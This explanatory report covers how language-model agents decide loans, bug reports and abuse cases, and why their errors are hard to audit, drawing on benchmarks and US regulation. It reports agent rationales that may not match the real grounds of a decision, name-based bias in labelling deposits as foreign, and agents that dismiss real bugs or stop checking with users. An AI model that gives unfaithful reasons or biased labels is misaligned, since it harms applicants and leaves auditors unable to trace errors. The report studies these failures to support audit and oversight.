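# Loan, bug-report and abuse decisions made by language-model agents, and why their errors are hard to audit

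## What a judgement call is and how a language-model agent makes one

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, trained to read and produce text, gathers information with software tools and then acts or issues a decision. Companies are using such agents to decide whether to grant a loan, whether a reported software fault is a bug or intended behaviour, and whether a customer is abusing a service. These decisions used to need a person's judgement. The agent usually gives a paragraph of reasons with its decision, and these can read well even when the decision is wrong. To find the errors, an auditor must first identify what kind of decision the agent made.

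### Rules, predictions and judgement calls

The following three cases are invented. A freelance translator applies for a loan. Her bank statements show a monthly income between €800 and €6,500, and the lender's policy requires "stable and sufficient income". A user reports that a spreadsheet program drops empty rows when it exports a file, and the manual does not mention empty rows. A customer of an online shop has asked for six refunds in two months, four for damaged goods and two for parcels she says never arrived.

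A rule settles some of the questions in each case, and two careful people with the same facts will answer those questions the same way. The lender may require two years of tax returns, the software team may accept only reports that name the program's version, and the shop may limit refunds to thirty days after delivery.

Other questions require a prediction, such as how likely the translator is to fall behind in the first year, how many users would complain if the export kept the empty rows, or how likely the customer is to claim a seventh refund. Past cases help to estimate the answers, and later events show how accurate the estimates were.

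A judgement call is a decision that the written rules and the recorded facts do not settle, so someone must interpret or weigh them. Examples include deciding whether an income is stable if it swings eightfold but has covered the rent every month, whether a missing row is a defect or a convenience, and whether six refunds point to a dishonest customer or a careless courier. A prediction can inform the decision without settling it. For example, a lender who estimates a 6% risk of default must still decide whether to accept that risk.

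Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, a conceptual essay on how machines make evaluation easy, draws similar distinctions within organisations. Prediction estimates what is likely, and evaluation compares a case with a criterion. Judgement determines which grounds matter and what follows from them, while authorisation determines whether those grounds are enough to commit the organisation. Hill argues that one of these activities can become easier without the others becoming easier too. For example, an agent may check a thousand files against a criterion overnight, but someone still has to decide whether the criterion was right.

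Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards, and *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark of 256 criminal cases from 18 countries, starts from it. A rule's content is set before the case arises, whereas a standard gets its content only when a court applies it to the case. "Two years of tax returns" is a rule and "stable income" is a standard. The benchmark pairs each court's judgment with two flawed alternatives written by lawyers, one that applies the rule rigidly and one that exercises discretion without grounds. An agent can make either mistake with the translator's application, by refusing everyone whose income varies or by approving her on an impression.

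### Rules engines, scoring models and agents

Lenders and shops automated decisions long before language models. In a rules engine, programmers write out the rules, such as "reject the application if the tax returns are missing." A scoring model computes a score from a fixed list of inputs, such as income, debts and years in business, and the lender approves the loan if the score reaches a threshold. Statisticians fit the model to past loans. After that, the same inputs always give the same score, and nothing outside the list can affect it.

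Under US credit law, the difference between mechanical scoring and judgement has legal consequences. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) bans discrimination in lending through Regulation B, which defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. Such a system counts as statistically sound only if the lender derives it from data on creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, develops it to assess creditworthiness for legitimate business ends, and validates it by accepted statistical methods, both at first and periodically afterwards. Any system that does not meet all these criteria is "judgmental". An agent that reads a file and weighs what it finds seems to fall into this category, as a human loan officer does, unless the lender has shown that it meets the criteria.

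In April 2026 the US federal banking agencies issued SR 26-2, new guidance on model risk that applies to quantitative models and expressly excludes generative and agentic AI. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) warns lenders not to treat the exclusion as a safe harbour, because credit policy, safety-and-soundness expectations and third-party risk guidance may still apply.

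Vendors present the agent's freedom as its advantage. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which describes what the company sells, compares a rules engine for payment fraud to a checklist and an agent to a seasoned investigator who can spot suspicious activity that breaks no clear rule. It lists refund approval among the "nuanced" decisions that suit an agent. The technical difference is that an agent's inputs are not fixed. It can choose which documents to open, and it has to turn their prose into facts before it can apply any criterion.

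Many systems combine the approaches. For *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) built an agent for small-business insurance and tested it on synthetic applications. They write that a rules engine works better once the relevant facts are available, and that a language model is useful when those facts are in messy business descriptions or underwriters' notes.

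### From the record to the action

An agent that decides a case goes through seven steps. It collects the record, retrieves the policy, interprets it, weighs the evidence, issues a decision, writes a rationale and triggers an action. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) documents most of these steps in a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste Bank. The prototype uses Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 to check corporate loan applications against the bank's lending policy. It supports a human reviewer and does not approve loans itself.

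Errors in collecting the record can go unnoticed. In one application, Voboril's agent correctly reported that an industry risk analysis was missing, but it was missing only because the agent had not received all the documents. In another, the file ended with a list of covenants (promises by the borrower, such as keeping a financial ratio) from an earlier loan. The agent could not determine which loan they belonged to and did not flag that the new loan lacked covenants. Text also leaves out tone of voice. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the sentence "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which listeners can hear as neutral or abusive depending on the tone.

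To retrieve the policy, a system typically converts the question into a list of numbers, searches a database for passages with similar numbers and adds those passages to the model's input. Richardson and colleagues warn that this search can return irrelevant or outdated passages. Voboril instead had the agent go through all 90 paragraphs of the policy in advance and extract the rules that an application could satisfy or break. Each of five runs produced 34 to 36 rules, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. The policy also refers to 38 other documents, which were outside the project. Such references account for most of the checks that ended in "missing information".

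One of the prototype's clearest errors came from its interpretation of "compliant". The agent identified a policy exception that applied to a loan, but returned "compliant" because the application already disclosed the exception. That reading is defensible, but the bank wanted every exception flagged.

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested how models weigh evidence on a related question, whether an agent should act or first ask its user. On cases that a written rule settled, three models had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on cases for acting and cases for asking) between 97.3% and 100%. On 149 short scenarios, most of them without such a rule, ten models agreed with the majority of three human annotators only 50.6% to 73.4% of the time. The models sometimes acted where the annotators would have held back, and sometimes did the reverse.

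Some of that gap comes from disagreement among the annotators, each of whom agreed with the other two on only 74% to 80% of scenarios. But one result looks like the rigidity that *JusticeAxis* describes. When the user's instruction no longer covered the proposed action, every model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the share of annotators' votes for acting fell from 81% to a near-even 53%. The annotators were three computer-science students and the scenarios were synthetic, so the percentages are weak evidence about decisions on loans or refunds. The contrast between settled and unsettled cases is more likely to carry over to such decisions.

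The agent picks its decision from a list of outcomes that its designers wrote. If the list contains only "approve" and "refuse", the agent must choose one even when the case is doubtful. Voboril allowed five outcomes, including "manual review required", which refers the case to a person. In 396 checks (36 rules on each of 11 applications), the agent marked 290 as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions, 38 as non-compliant, 25 as missing information and 2 as needing manual review. Perhaps few of the rules called for judgement, or perhaps the agent settled questions that it should have referred; the counts are consistent with both.

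The rationale is the set of reasons the model writes out with its decision. It is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. A fluent rationale may not be faithful, and Kath and colleagues list explanations that diverge from the model's internal reasoning among the risks of using language models against abuse.

Finally the agent acts, by sending the refusal, closing the report or blocking the account. It can pick the wrong account or amount even after a sound decision. Its caution may also change when it can use tools. All ten models Pochampally tested asked the user less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unknown. Still, a company that tests an agent only by asking it to judge sample cases may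 overestimate how often it will stop and check.

An agent with no power to act can still end up making decisions. Legal 500 describes a hypothetical bank that buys a tool to enter borrowers' financial statements. The tool starts to flag covenant problems and then to draft credit memos. Eventually risk ratings change with its output, but nobody has updated the credit policy to reflect this.

### Adverse decisions and two kinds of error

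An adverse decision is a decision against the person concerned, such as refusing a loan, dismissing a bug report or sanctioning a customer. The term is broader than "adverse action" in Regulation B, which covers only credit and has exceptions, for instance where the law forbids the loan. An adverse decision is wrong if a correct judgement would not have gone against the person. A wrong favourable decision is the opposite error, and it harms different people.

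| Setting | Wrong adverse decision | Who bears the cost | Wrong favourable decision | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid | The applicant; the lender forgoes interest | The lender approves a bad loan | The lender; the borrower, who takes on a debt too large to repay |
| Bug reports | The team dismisses a real defect as intended behaviour | The reporter and every other user who meets the defect | The team accepts a non-bug as a bug | The developers, who lose time; users who relied on the old behaviour |
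| Abuse | The company sanctions an honest customer | The customer, who loses money or an account | The company leaves an abuser alone | The company; other customers, through prices or stricter rules |

Whether a false flag or a missed violation does more harm depends on what happens after the agent flags something. Voboril's agent tended to flag too much, which she considers better than missing violations. That is reasonable in a bank where a reviewer reads every flag, but an agent with the same tendency that blocked accounts on its own would lock out honest customers.

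Two statistical terms help describe these errors. The base rate is the share of cases that truly belong to a class, such as the share of customers who are abusers. When the base rate is low, an agent that wrongly flags even a small share of honest customers can make more false accusations than true ones. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence.

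### Three standards of correctness

To call a decision wrong one needs something to compare it with, and the three settings differ in what that is.

The standard for a loan decision is whether the borrower later repays or defaults. This standard works better for groups of loans than for single ones. If a lender makes a hundred loans that each have a true default risk of 6%, about six borrowers will default, and none of those defaults shows that the lender misjudged. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, its official commentary on the definitions in Regulation B, suggests that lenders calculate the delinquency rate for each interval of the score, which is in effect a calibration check. The check works only for loans that the lender made, since a refused applicant has no chance to repay.

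For a bug report, the standard is what the software's owner intended. If the developers wrote in a design note that the export omits empty rows to save space, the behaviour is intended, even if the user finds it inconvenient. If they never thought about empty rows, they have to form an intention when the report arrives, much as a court decides what a legal standard requires. An agent that closes such a report as "intended" attributes to the developers a decision they never made.

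To accuse a customer of abuse, a company has to judge both what she did and what she intended. No later event shows whether that judgement was right, as repayment does for a loan. A seventh refund claim would be equally consistent with dishonesty and bad luck. Human labels are also a less reliable standard for checking these judgements than they seem. Kath and colleagues describe studies in which annotators agreed only moderately on subtly toxic statements, and in which annotators' own psychological traits predicted how much harm they saw. Those studies concern language, not refunds, but a company has the same difficulty when it judges intent from an order history. It also has to decide how much proof to require before it acts.

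### What an auditor needs

Besides a standard of correctness, an auditor needs a record of the decision and a way to find errors. The record should preserve what the agent read, which version of the policy it used, what it decided and what it did. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifiable claims by agents, works through an underwriting decision under New York insurance rules. The agent stores its verdict, the policy clause it cites and a digest of the policy text, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. An examiner can rerun the checks against the stored sources. So far the example runs on mock databases. Even in full operation, the checks would show that the agent cited a genuine clause, but not whether the clause fitted the case or influenced the verdict.

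Finding the errors is harder, as Voboril's evaluation illustrates. Her agent caught 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that human reviewers had already marked. It also flagged exceptions the reviewers had missed, such as absent collateral, so the true total in the 11 files is unknown. Checking whether every result was right would have taken a great deal of expert time, and Voboril and a bank expert looked closely only at selected findings. A violation that both the reviewers and the agent missed would most likely be among the 290 checks marked "compliant", which nobody had a reason to re-examine.

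## Loan decisions: from documents to approval or refusal

Voboril's prototype covers one stage of underwriting, the check against the bank's policy. An underwriter establishes what the applicant earns, owns and owes, compares the result with the lender's policy, and approves or refuses the loan. Each step relies on the one before, so misreading a bank statement can determine the outcome long after anyone has looked at the statement.

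### Calculation and judgement in underwriting

| Step | Calculation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Copying amounts, dates and account numbers | Deciding what a payment is: wages, a gift, a loan |
| Calculating income | Adding and averaging | Choosing which payments count, and over what period |
| Checking policy | Comparing ratios with limits | Interpreting terms such as "stable income" |
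| Judging exceptions | Detecting that a ratio is over its limit | Deciding whether other strengths make up for it |
| Deciding | Comparing a credit score with a threshold | Weighing the file when it conflicts with the score |
| Stating reasons | Listing the limits the applicant failed | Choosing which reasons mattered most |

Calculating income often takes judgement as well as arithmetic. Suppose the freelance translator averaged €3,100 a month over two years but only €2,600 over the last twelve months, and that her debt payments, including the new loan, would come to €1,100 a month. The payments take up 35% of her income on the two-year average and 42% on the recent one. If the lender's limit is 40%, the choice of period decides whether she meets it. An agent that uses the recent average has made a judgement, but the file may show only the ratio and the failed limit.

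A lender can remove that judgement by fixing the period in its policy. Exceptions are harder to settle in advance because they involve considering whether to depart from the policy. Salesforce's *Approve and Close Loan Applications*, the documentation for a lending product, describes a sensible division of labour. A rules engine can automatically record any ratio outside the recommended range. An underwriter who wants to approve a loan that is too large for the property's value records the details for a supervisor to review.

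### What lenders use agents for in 2026

The Dutch bank ING uses an agent for mortgage applications that would normally need manual assessment. The agent extracts information from the documents and checks it. ING says it also helps explain possible outcomes and suggests ways to move a case forward. An employee makes the final decision on every application. Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process* reports that ING piloted the agent in March 2026 and then prepared to extend it. By June, about 50 mortgage specialists were using it, according to DutchNews' *ING is first Dutch bank to use AI to check mortgage applications* (2026).

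NL Times, citing Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that about 80% of the mortgage applications ING receives fall outside its standard criteria, for instance because the applicant is self-employed or within ten years of retirement. The agent handles these applications, which call for the most judgement. An employee makes the decision, but only after the agent has selected the facts and suggested what to do with them. ING's announcement includes no figures on how often employees disagree with the agent, so readers cannot tell from it how much the employees' decisions add.

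Deutsche Bank's plans are less clear. Its technology chief, Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, told Reuters in October 2026 that AI could shorten lending decisions from weeks to minutes for smaller companies, and from months to weeks for multinationals. *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*, CNA's English version of the interview, says the project went live in the summer and is already speeding up some decisions. But the German version, *Deutsche Bank macht sich fit für die "KI-Ökonomie"* (Sims and Ersen, 2026), presents the shorter times as a goal and the project as under way. Neither article says who makes the final decision, or whether the time saved comes from a language model, a scoring model or better data handling. Deverdun also described ADA, an internal platform for developing and controlling agents, but did not connect it to the loan decisions.

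In a 2026 press release, *Angel Ai Bypasses Biased Bankers and CPAs*, the US lender Sun West Mortgage Company promises "5-Minute Warranted Loan Decisions" from its AngelAi system. Its chief executive, Pavan Agarwal, claims that artificial intelligence now runs "the entire process", but the achievement the company announces is narrower. AngelAi can calculate a borrower's income from the source documents in under seven minutes, without human intervention. The company calls the results "flawless" but gives no error rate and cites no outside test. Such a test would be useful because the company itself describes income calculation as the most "subjective component of underwriting".

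Other descriptions of the system do not show that it issues final approvals by itself. Disruption Banking refers to "AI-generated pre-approvals" backed by a Sun West warranty, and a pre-approval normally comes before the lender's final commitment. The Warren Group's *A Mortgage in Under an Hour* reports that an earlier Sun West system, Morgan, performed most approval functions but left unusual loan conditions for review.

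It is also unclear how closely AngelAi resembles the language models in this report. Sun West says it is based on a proprietary "Transactional Language Model" and calls it deterministic, and AngelAi markets it as unlike typical large language models.

Across the industry, conventional scoring is much more common than AI underwriting. According to slides from the Texas Department of Savings and Mortgage Lending's *AI and Blockchain in the Mortgage Industry* (2025), 93% of banks and 90% of nonbank mortgage lenders have a credit scoring and analysis tool, while 39% and 32% have AI-driven underwriting, which need not involve a language model. The figures for agentic AI are 39% and 37%, but that category includes customer chatbots, so it does not measure how many lenders let agents work on applications. Lenders may use language models most often for less conspicuous tasks, such as extracting data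 from clients' files. Tools for this are in place at 81% of banks and 66% of nonbanks, though the slides do not separate language models from older extraction software.

A lender may find it hard to draw the boundary in its own systems. According to Legal 500, a single vendor platform may combine a predictive model that rates borrowers, a generative model that drafts the credit memo, and an agent that moves the case through the process.

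### How accurately models read a loan file

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven language models on the reading step, using a set of 188 test cases for mortgage assistants. Each case contains a 60-day bank statement, a standard US loan application form and a question about them, such as which deposits count as large or whether the payroll deposits match the employers the applicant listed. The researchers work at Columbia University and at Tidalwave, a mortgage-AI company that helped fund the study.

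Privacy rules out publishing real statements, so the researchers used summary statistics from 300 of them to generate synthetic ones with similar patterns. They took questions that users had asked a working loan chatbot, removed or rewrote any that were subjective or ambiguous, and were left with 47. For each question, they made four cases by editing the documents until a chosen answer was correct. For example, if the chosen answer was three "buy now, pay later" purchases, a program added or deleted such purchases until there were three.

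The main score is F1, which gives partial credit for lists. It combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the model listed) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a list should contain four transactions and a model names those four plus two others, its precision is 67%, its recall 100% and its F1 80%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% overall. It answered 97% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but scored 72.2% on lists of transactions, the most common type of question.

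Most of the list errors were wrongly added transactions. Gemini included at least one wrong transaction in 36.7% of the list questions and never left out a correct one. Extra debts count against the applicant, while extra income makes the loan look safer to the lender than it is.

Toles and colleagues reviewed all 36 of Gemini's wrong answers in one set of transaction questions. In 12, it misclassified a transaction, for example by counting a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase. In 10, it failed to match values, such as by accepting rent payments that totaled more than the application stated. In another 8, it lacked knowledge of the trade, in one case treating all wire transfers as international. Giving the models the underwriting guide of Fannie Mae, which helps set US mortgage guidelines, did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The researchers think this is because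 the guide deals mostly with procedure and does not settle questions such as whether a monthly payment to a roommate counts as rent.

Gemini's mistakes were also consistent. Each question and answer had two sets of documents. Gemini got the second set wrong 76% of the time when it had got the first wrong, compared with 7.1% when it had got the first right. A lender that relied on Gemini would probably make the same mistake on many similar applications.

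CRIT is a method designed to reduce the over-inclusion. The model lists every transaction that might be relevant, states the assumptions behind each and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. A program then discards everything rated below 5. CRIT raised the scores of six of the seven models, with Gemini reaching 83.6%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 80.7% to 77.8%. The ordinary prompt had told models not to write out their reasoning, whereas CRIT asked them to, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning and not from the confidence threshold.

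These scores probably overstate how well the models would judge real loan applications. The benchmark has no decisions to approve or refuse, and no subjective questions, because those have no answer to score against. But a working product might do better than a model answering from a single short prompt.

### How a name can alter a loan file

One question in the study asked which deposits "could be of foreign origin". Toles and colleagues inserted a deposit described as "ACH CREDIT" (ACH is a US network for bank transfers) followed by a sender's name, which they built from common first names and surnames in six languages. Together, the seven models classed deposits from people with English names as foreign in 15.7% of cases, and those from people with non-English names in 74.0%.

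| Model | F1 | F1 with CRIT | English personal names classed as foreign | Non-English personal names classed as foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 83.6% | 0% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9% | 80.4% | 0% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.0% | 72.6% | 20% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.1% | 61.6% | 40% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.2% | 59.8% | 30% | 86% |
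| Mistral Small 24B | 38.5% | 42.4% | 20% | 62% |

The wording "could be" might explain a high rate for every name, since almost any deposit could have come from abroad, but it doesn't explain the difference between names. The rate was highest, at 92.4%, for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese characters. US bank statements seldom print names in these characters, so that figure may not reflect typical statements. But the models also labelled 52.9% of deposits as foreign when the same names were in Latin letters, and 46.4% of those with Spanish or French names. Each model was tested on only ten names per language, so the results for individual models are rough.

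CRIT cut the average gap between English and non-English names from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points, and with GPT-5.5 it removed the gap for personal names. Much of the problem may therefore come from models guessing, which designers can limit. The names of payment systems also had an effect, even on questions unrelated to foreign money. Many migrant workers send money through informal systems such as hawala. Gemini included transactions through these systems 23.2 percentage points more often than those through formal services based outside the US, while Claude included them 7.1 points less often.

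Classing a deposit as foreign can lead to a refusal. In an invented example, an applicant needs $30,000 in documented funds to buy a house. She has $32,000, of which $6,000 came from her sister, who lives in the same city and has a Hindi name. The agent labels the sister's deposit as possibly foreign. The lender's procedure counts foreign money only after the applicant has documented its source, so the agent leaves out the deposit and counts only $26,000. The lender refuses the loan for "insufficient verified funds".

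The stated reason is consistent with the file. It contains neither the sister's name nor the word "foreign", and a reviewer who checks the sum will find that $26,000 is less than $30,000. To find the error, the reviewer would have to ask why the agent excluded the deposit. MortarBench did not test this chain of events, so how often it happens is unknown. Experiments that vary only an applicant's name and compare the final decisions would detect it more directly.

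### Language models and ordinary credit models

Once someone has put the facts into a table, a lender can estimate the risk of default without a language model. Many scoring models use logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) compared logistic regression with ten language models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and FinMA families. It used loan data from Ghana (614 applications), Germany (1,000) and the United States (1,451). The language models were already old when the study appeared in August 2025, so it cannot show how well the models of 2026 would do.

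A language model reads text, so each row of the table has to become text first. The researchers tried several formats, including "age is 32, sex is female, loan duration is 48 months" and "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan for 48 months". The facts were the same, but the models' scores changed with the format. Some applicants must therefore have received a different answer because of the format alone. No format was best for every model and dataset. On the Ghanaian data one model did best with full sentences, while on the German data the two FinMA models, which had been trained on financial text, did better with lists and short statements. The format also changed the gap between the results for men and women.

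With the default format, none of the language models beat logistic regression, and most did no better than a rule that approves everyone or refuses everyone. The paper is inconsistent about the other formats. The caption to its main chart mentions a few modest wins over logistic regression, but the conclusion says every language model did worse than logistic regression when given no examples. Including up to eight solved examples in the prompt improved the models' scores by 4.9% to 59.6%.

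The comparison favours logistic regression in one respect, because the researchers trained it on 80% of each dataset. Still, a lender with years of loan records does face this choice between a trained regression and a language model. For the Ghanaian data, the researchers asked the models whether the applicant was likely to repay, but scored the answers against whether the bank had granted the request. A model could therefore score badly by disagreeing with the bank's loan officers, even if it was right about repayment.

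The researchers also tried to trace which inputs influenced the models. In the examples they examined from the US data, the loan's identification number had a large effect. They consider this part of their work inconclusive, but it illustrates a risk when inputs are not fixed, because an agent that reads the whole file will see the identification number unless someone removes it.

Azime and colleagues recommend that lenders keep a validated conventional model as the baseline and treat a language model's output as decision support until the language model does better on both accuracy and fairness. The conventional model would still depend on whatever extracted the facts. If an agent overstates the translator's debts, logistic regression will use the wrong figure.

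### Reasons for refusal under US law

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give many refused applicants an explanation. According to Legal 500, when the rules require a statement of reasons, the lender must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal, whatever technology it used. This duty also covers business credit, although the notice procedures differ for some business applicants. A statement to the translator would need a reason such as "income too variable for the amount requested" rather than "the model declined your application."

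An agent can easily give a specific reason for a refusal, but it is harder to meet the requirement that the reason be the one that mattered. In the example of the sister's deposit, the reason "insufficient verified funds" identifies the limit that the applicant failed but not the label that made her fail it. If the letter had mentioned a possible foreign deposit, she could have corrected the mistake with one document. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, with exceptions, will give people rights to notice, explanation, correction and human review when automated systems make consequential decisions about them, including lending decisions. The right to correction will be of little use to applicants who cannot find out which fact was wrong.

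The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. The rule took effect on 21 July. Under the test, a lender could break the law with a practice that was neutral on its face but disproportionately harmed a protected group. The bureau had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

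The change is contested. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the old wording to 1977 and argues that the bureau's reading contradicts 50 years of authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the new interpretation.

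The change matters for agents because the kind of error MortarBench found can occur without anyone intending it. A lender might ask the same question about foreign deposits for every file and never mention nationality. An examiner who looks only for direct evidence of intent would probably find none, even if applicants with Hindi names had to document their deposits far more often. An applicant might still argue that labeling identical deposits differently because of a name is unequal treatment, rather than a neutral practice with an unequal effect.

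### Bank guidance on models and agents

A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that such systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to determine suitable controls for them through its own risk management. The guidance still covers conventional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

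The guidance therefore treats the parts of a mixed lending system differently. A logistic regression that estimates default is a "model" because it applies statistical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The guidance recommends validating such models, including by comparing their estimates with what later happened. A simple rules engine is not a model, and an agent that reads bank statements is outside the guidance's scope. But the guidance also treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of the model's risk. If the agent calculates the income used in the regression, a thorough validation would have to examine the agent's figures too.

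SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the models it covers. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says it withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models when it adopted the guidance in SR 26-2.

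The OCC partly filled the gap for agents on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. It covers generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions, but creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that examiners may look more closely at systems with more autonomy and at those whose decisions are more serious and harder to reverse. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that can move money may pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

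National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists human approval for consequential decisions, and records detailed enough to reconstruct the AI's significant actions, among the controls that banks should consider. For a loan refusal, those records would have to include the intermediate labels. If the log held only the final total of $26,000, an examiner could not trace the missing $6,000 to the name of the applicant's sister.

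## Bug reports: defect or intended behaviour

Whether a reported fault is a bug depends on what the software's owners intended, and often nobody wrote that down. An agent can read all the source code, run the program and reproduce what the user saw, and still not know whether the behaviour was intended.

### What the code and the report leave open

Suppose the manual for the spreadsheet program that drops empty rows on export has one relevant sentence: "Export writes the data in your sheet to a text file." On one reading, an empty row contains no data, so the export matches the manual and the agent should close the report. On another, the data include each row's position, so the user has found a defect: an entry moves from row 12 to row 10, and anyone who looks up entries by row number gets the wrong one.

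The code is consistent with both readings. One line skips every row without content, so the programmer clearly meant to skip some rows. But she may only have wanted to cut off the thousands of blank rows below the last entry, without considering a blank row in the middle of a table. Running the program only confirms the user's report that the rows disappear.

Existing tests may not help an agent decide whether reported behaviour is a defect. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026), an account of agents that continuously test and repair two software products, describes a service that passed 38 unit tests (small tests of individual functions) and then failed every job it accepted. An agent that took the passing tests as proof of correct behaviour would have dismissed a valid complaint.

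The owners can also decide what behaviour they want after the report arrives. Suppose the agent closes the empty-rows report as intended behaviour, and a month later the team decides to keep the rows and rewrites the manual. The closure now looks wrong. It would look right if the team had instead added "empty rows are omitted", although the agent's grounds for it would be no better. An auditor therefore needs the documentation as it stood on the day of the decision. Even that may not record what the owners intended, in which case only they can decide whether the behaviour is a defect.

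Roy lists this gap among his open problems. His method starts from a list of everything the product claims to support. For older software whose specification exists only in people's knowledge and habits, someone would first have to reconstruct that list from documentation, usage data and user behaviour. He advises against using the method where the ground truth is weak or unobservable.

Accepting intended behaviour as a bug also does damage, and agents can make the damage worse. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) points out that when a repair agent takes over an accepted report, the report becomes the specification for the repair. If one agent accepts the empty-rows report, the next may put the rows back and break the scripts of users who relied on the compact files.

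### Bugs that were not bugs, and bugs from outside

People also find this decision hard. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) manually inspected more than 7,000 issue reports and found that 33.8% of those labelled as bugs did not describe a fault to correct (cited in Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez, *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, 2026). The share was 29.1% among the 1,880 issues from the cloud-computing project OpenStack in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021).

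Another 11.3% of the OpenStack issues were real bugs whose cause lay outside the project. Typically, a package stops working because another package it depends on has changed. The fix may still belong in the first package, even when its maintainers (the people who look after it) can truthfully reply that the fault was not in their own code. Wright, Chen and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) found in *InEx-Bug* that maintainers closed 28.1% of these reports with a change to their own code, though the sample contained only 37 of them.

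### Six models on 428 reports

Gupta and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested how well language models make these distinctions. They used 428 closed reports from 103 packages on npm, a large registry of JavaScript software. Human annotators had labelled 214 of the reports as describing no bug, 107 as bugs in the package itself and 107 as bugs with an outside cause. Six models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, released in 2025 and early 2026, classified every report under each of three prompts, making 18 configurations. The researchers ran each configuration three times and took the majority label for each report.

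The best configuration, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on 81.5% of the reports. Its prompt omitted one of the original prompt's rules, about faults in upstream libraries (code that a package builds on). Experts had written the rule and it was valid, but all six models scored higher overall without it. The share of bugs with outside causes that Gemini 3 Flash recognised rose by 35.5 percentage points.

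Across all configurations, 24.3% of the answers were wrong. The errors were very unevenly distributed, as the counts in the study show:

| True class | Answers | Wrong label of any kind | Wrongly labelled "not a bug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the package itself | 1,926 | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Bug with an outside cause | 1,926 | 50.6% | 31.6% |
| Not a bug | 3,852 | 17.3% | – |

The 50.6% figure combines two kinds of error. In 366 of the 975 wrong answers about bugs with an outside cause, the model recognised the bug but attributed it to the package itself, which wastes some of the developers' time. In the other 609, it dismissed a real bug, which is the wrong adverse decision. It did this about three times as often as it did for bugs in the package itself.

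The balanced classes also affect the totals, because half of the reports were real bugs, a larger share than issue trackers usually contain. In a random sample of 377 npm issues, Wright and colleagues found that 58.9% were not bugs, 27.9% were bugs in the package, 9.8% were bugs with an outside cause and 3.4% were too unclear to classify. If the error rates in the table held for that mix, leaving out the unclear reports, the models would be right about 81% of the time instead of 76%, because bugs with an outside cause, the hardest class, would be rarer. Out of 1,000 reports, they would dismiss about 565, including about 60 real bugs. More than half of those 60 would have an outside cause, although such bugs would make up only a tenth of the reports.

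### A second look at dismissed reports

Gupta and colleagues then split the decision into stages. In the first stage, a model decides whether the report describes a bug. If the answer is no, a different model re-checks the report and can overturn the dismissal. This second model sees the first model's reasons, with an instruction to treat them as an opinion that may be wrong, and it needs clear evidence to change the result. In early trials, the same model re-checked its own answer, and it often repeated its reasoning and confirmed its mistake. The last stage is to determine where the bug came from.

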